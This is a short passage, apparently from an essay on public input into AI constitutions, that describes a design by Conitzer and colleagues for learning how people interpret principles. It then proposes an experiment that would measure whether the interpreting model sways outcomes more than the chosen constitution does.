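Conitzer and colleagues describe a design that would give people more control over how principles are interpreted. People would rank actual replies and explain their rankings using a fixed list of principles. The system would learn from these answers how people apply each principle and how to combine the principles when they conflict. This would require many more answers than a vote on rules, and it would bring back the difficulties of learning from comparisons.

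The objection is probably more serious for some rules than for others, and developers could measure how serious it is. They could train two models on the same public constitution, each with a different language model interpreting it, and a third on the company's own constitution with one of those two interpreters. If the models' replies differ more between interpreters than between constitutions, the public vote has had very little influence on them.
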